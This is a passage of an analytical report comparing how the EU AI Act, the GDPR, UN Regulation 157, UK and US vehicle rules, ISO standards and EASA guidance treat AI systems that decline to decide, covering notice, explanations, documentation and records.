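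Article 13 is weaker on reasons. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". A provider whose system can explain its rejections would have to say so, but the article doesn't clearly require anyone to build that ability.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its "capacities and limitations", interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. A loan officer can't interpret "no decision" correctly without some idea of what causes it, so Article 14 arguably requires that overseers be told at least the type of rejection. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider could argue that a training course is enough.

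The record-keeping rule is the simplest of the four. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 12 as requiring automatic logs, kept for at least six months. None of these articles requires anyone to tell the loan applicant that the system declined to decide. Article 26 requires a more general notice, in which deployers tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

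### Postponed dates and an exception

These duties do not apply yet. A regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12 to 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

If a bank puts its scoring system into service before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after "significant changes" to its design. Raising the threshold probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but adding a reject option might. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

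Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The postponement doesn't affect this right, because it covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian social ministry's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment didn't change it.

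On a literal reading, the right already exists. But Article 86 covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and the rule that makes a system high-risk has been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Many deployers could also cite the exception for older systems.

### Mail filters and type-approved vehicles

A company's phishing filter would probably face none of these duties, because Annex III doesn't list mail filtering. The nearest entry is for safety components of critical infrastructure. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include software that adjusts traffic lights but exclude a tool that monitors an energy network "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Even if a filter came under this entry, its users would have no right to an explanation, because Article 86 excludes that entry.

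Cars need type approval, in which an authority approves a model before sale, and the Act leaves such products mostly to their own laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* shows that only the classification rule, an article on road tests and the closing articles apply to them, so Articles 13 and 14 do not. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. These limits apply even though the European Commission's draft *High-risk AI in regulated products* treats lane assistance as a safety component, because a fault could steer the car into a collision.

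The AI Act's closing articles affect vehicles indirectly, by amending vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* gives the amendment for farm vehicles. Future type-approval rules could therefore include something like Article 13. Until the Commission writes them, a carmaker has no duty under the Act to document when its classifier declines to identify a shape at the kerb.

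### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and has no list of high-risk uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Companies can still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires it, but they must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

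In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice settled what information people must receive about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

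The Court suggested that it might be enough in such a case to tell her to what extent different data "would have led to a different result", which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. This gives the computer methods in earlier sections some legal relevance, but the Court left the assessment to the Austrian court and did not consider whether a single counterfactual could mislead her.

Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. A lender that fears applicants will game its threshold could also try this, although wanting to prevent evasion does not make the threshold a trade secret.

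### Is a rejection a "decision"?

These requirements all depend on there being a decision, and neither the AI Act nor the GDPR mentions a system that passes a case to a person because its prediction is too uncertain. For example, a lender's system might decline to decide an application, and a loan officer might then refuse it.

On the narrow reading, the rejection is only a step in the process. The officer made the decision, so it was not "based solely on automated processing", and Articles 15 and 22 give no right to an explanation of the automated part. The GDPR treats human intervention as a safeguard, so it would be odd to penalise a lender for providing it before anyone asked. A day's wait for an officer is also not a significant effect.

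The broad reading starts from an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The CJEU (2023) held that the score could itself be a decision, even though the bank had the final say, because the score played a "determining role" in the outcome. Banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by calling the score a "preparatory act". By the same logic, the rejection is itself an automated act, and the remaining question is how much it affects the applicant.

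The answer may then depend on what happens to the applications after the system abstains. If officers decide 1,000 of them within two days and approve 550, the abstention determines very little. If officers demand so many documents that 930 applicants give up, the abstention has nearly the same effect as a refusal. The broad reading would therefore cover the lender from the earlier argument about feigned uncertainty, while the narrow reading might not.

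The comparison with SCHUFA has limits, because the bank in that case received a score that pointed towards an answer, whereas a bare "no decision" gives the officer nothing to follow. The Court was also concerned that the customer could get an explanation from neither company, which is less likely when one lender runs both the system and the review. The narrow reading seems better when the review is prompt and genuine, and the broad one when the review is mostly a formality. A lender that shows officers the system's prediction along with the rejection has a weaker case for the narrow reading, because the prediction may sway them.

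Article 86 of the AI Act avoids part of this problem because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if they aren't fully automated. An applicant whom the officer refuses could therefore ask about the system's role, and an honest answer would include the fact that it had declined to decide. The lender could reply that the refusal wasn't based on the output "no decision", but this would be unconvincing if the officer had seen a score.

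The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. It could matter more for deferred cases, because a human decides them and the GDPR right is most doubtful there. Article 86 would give the applicant notice of the rejection and the main elements of the officer's decision, but it is unclear whether it would also give the reason the system was unsure.

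For mail, the debate usually makes little practical difference. Quarantining a parcel notice for an afternoon has no legal effect on anyone, though quarantining a job offer until its deadline has passed is more likely to have one.

Article 22 may also change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's proposed GDPR reform would stop treating such decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this proposal. The states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations on the final text come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

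### Transition demands under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. It dates from 2020, and a later amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The car must recognise when it has to return control to the driver and then issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request.

If the driver does not respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed would travel about 360 metres in that time. Ten seconds is longer than many simulator experiments allow, but some drivers may still not have checked the mirror by then.

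The demand must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. A manufacturer may add explanatory text, such as "Unclear object, right", but doesn't have to. Making the text optional seems sensible, because a long spoken reason worked badly in one of the simulator experiments.

For each transition demand, the car must record the date, the time and a cause from a fixed list, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use.

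The list is too coarse to explain a rejection. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load that falls off a lorry. A demand that followed a low certainty score would probably also be recorded as an unplanned event, and an investigator could not tell from the entry whether the object was ambiguous or novel to the classifier. If the car only slowed down to gather more images, it might record nothing.

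Manufacturers must also document for the approval authority, but not for the driver, how far the sensors can detect objects and what the car does when conditions such as heavy rain shorten that range. This documentation covers foreseeable causes of uncertainty.

A broader set of UN rules would cover automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026, and the forum that adopts vehicle regulations was due to vote on it in June. UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so a successful vote would make the rules binding around the start of 2027 at the earliest. The draft relies on monitoring after sale and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A good safety case would have to address cases where the system's perception fails or is uncertain, but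 it is written for a regulator, and a manufacturer can produce one without explaining anything to the people in the car.

### National rules in the UK and the US

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the term "transition demand". The person in the driving seat must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to take over, and the car must handle the situation safely if they don't take over. These requirements cover notice and timing but not the reason for the demand.

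The Act is stronger on investigation. Ministers can require companies to collect and share information, and a company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. They could ask why a classifier was unsure, but they would depend on what the company had stored. Much of this still needs detailed regulations, and the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

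In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal authority approves a driving system before sale. The main federal records come from a standing order that NHTSA last revised in June 2025. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use shortly before the impact, with the most serious reported within five days. The order does not cover requests for help that end without a crash.

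Recall rules lead to fuller explanations. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to NHTSA and explain how it came to light. In its report on the school buses, for example, Waymo explained a fault in software that had been confident. A pattern of unnecessary rejections would lead to a similar report only if the company or NHTSA considered it a safety defect. NHTSA has also announced new rules for cars without manual controls, but these cover equipment such as gear selectors, wipers and lamps, not what a car reports when its software is uncertain.

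### Standards on the known limits of perception

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera can work as designed and still fail to distinguish a pedestrian from a post at dusk. Under the standard, the weakness in perception is a functional insufficiency, and the dim light that exposes it is a triggering condition. Developers look for such pairs, judge the risk, and change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also test cars and monitor those in use to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

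ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components. It covers the choice of training data, safety requirements for the model, and the evidence that the model meets them. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which is a step below a full standard.

Together, the two documents give the most detailed treatment of documentation for cars, and a careful developer who followed them would know many of the conditions in which a classifier tends to decline. They work better for ambiguous inputs than for novel ones, because engineers can list dusk, glare and fog in advance but not an object nobody has thought of, such as a carnival float. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer requires them, and their readers are engineers, not drivers.

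### Aviation guidance and the system's own doubt

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, goes further than the road vehicle rules above. Its guidance on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, covers systems that assist or work with people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Applicants should identify which outputs need an explanation and make each explanation clear, valid and available when the operator can use it. An explanation that would distract a pilot during landing could wait or appear only on request. Takeover requests raise the same timing problem, which the road vehicle rules leave to the manufacturer.

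Under the guidance, the system should also check that its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for and indicate how confident it is in its output. Both results should be recorded. Operators should learn what to do when confidence is low or an input is outside the limits. Low confidence roughly corresponds to ambiguity, and an input outside the limits to novelty, so a pilot might learn which kind of uncertainty was present.

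The explanations that EASA's guidance asks for are mainly about the outputs that operators use in their work. An applicant could meet the confidence objective with a number or a coloured light, and no objective covers explaining why confidence is low. The guidance isn't binding law. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025, and the July 2026 amendment requires aviation rules for AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

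### What no text requires

The table compares the texts on the four duties.

| Text | Notice | Reason | Documentation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12–14 | None for the affected person | Only "where applicable" | Accuracy and known limits | Automatic logs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, after an adverse decision | For the decision, not clearly for the rejection | No | No |
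| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Only if the rejection is a decision | Only if the rejection is a decision | No | No specific duty |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, to the driver | Optional text | To the approval authority | Time and broad cause |
| UK Act of 2024 | Yes, to the person in the driving seat | No | Mostly left to regulations | Ministers can require it |
| US crash reporting order | No | No | No | Certain crashes only |
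| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | Yes, for engineers | Monitoring in use |
| EASA guidance | Yes, as a level of confidence | For outputs, not separately for doubt | Yes | Yes |

No text in the table expressly requires a system to report whether it classified an input as ambiguous or novel, although EASA's two checks come close. None expressly requires the operator to disclose the threshold or the priorities that led to it, but on the broad reading of the GDPR, an applicant could argue that the threshold is part of the procedure "actually applied".

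The texts that provide for explanations set no test of whether an explanation names the true cause of a rejection, which the noise test tried to check. EASA's requirement that explanations be valid comes closest. None of the texts requires evidence that reviewers make better decisions after reading an explanation.

The texts also deal mainly with single decisions, single cars or general limits. None expressly requires an operator to count rejections with a shared cause as they happen, a count that managers needed during the San Francisco power cut. None requires an operator to publish how often its system declines, or how that rate differs between groups. Article 13 calls for performance figures for particular groups "when appropriate", but those figures could look normal even if a lender feigned uncertainty about one group.
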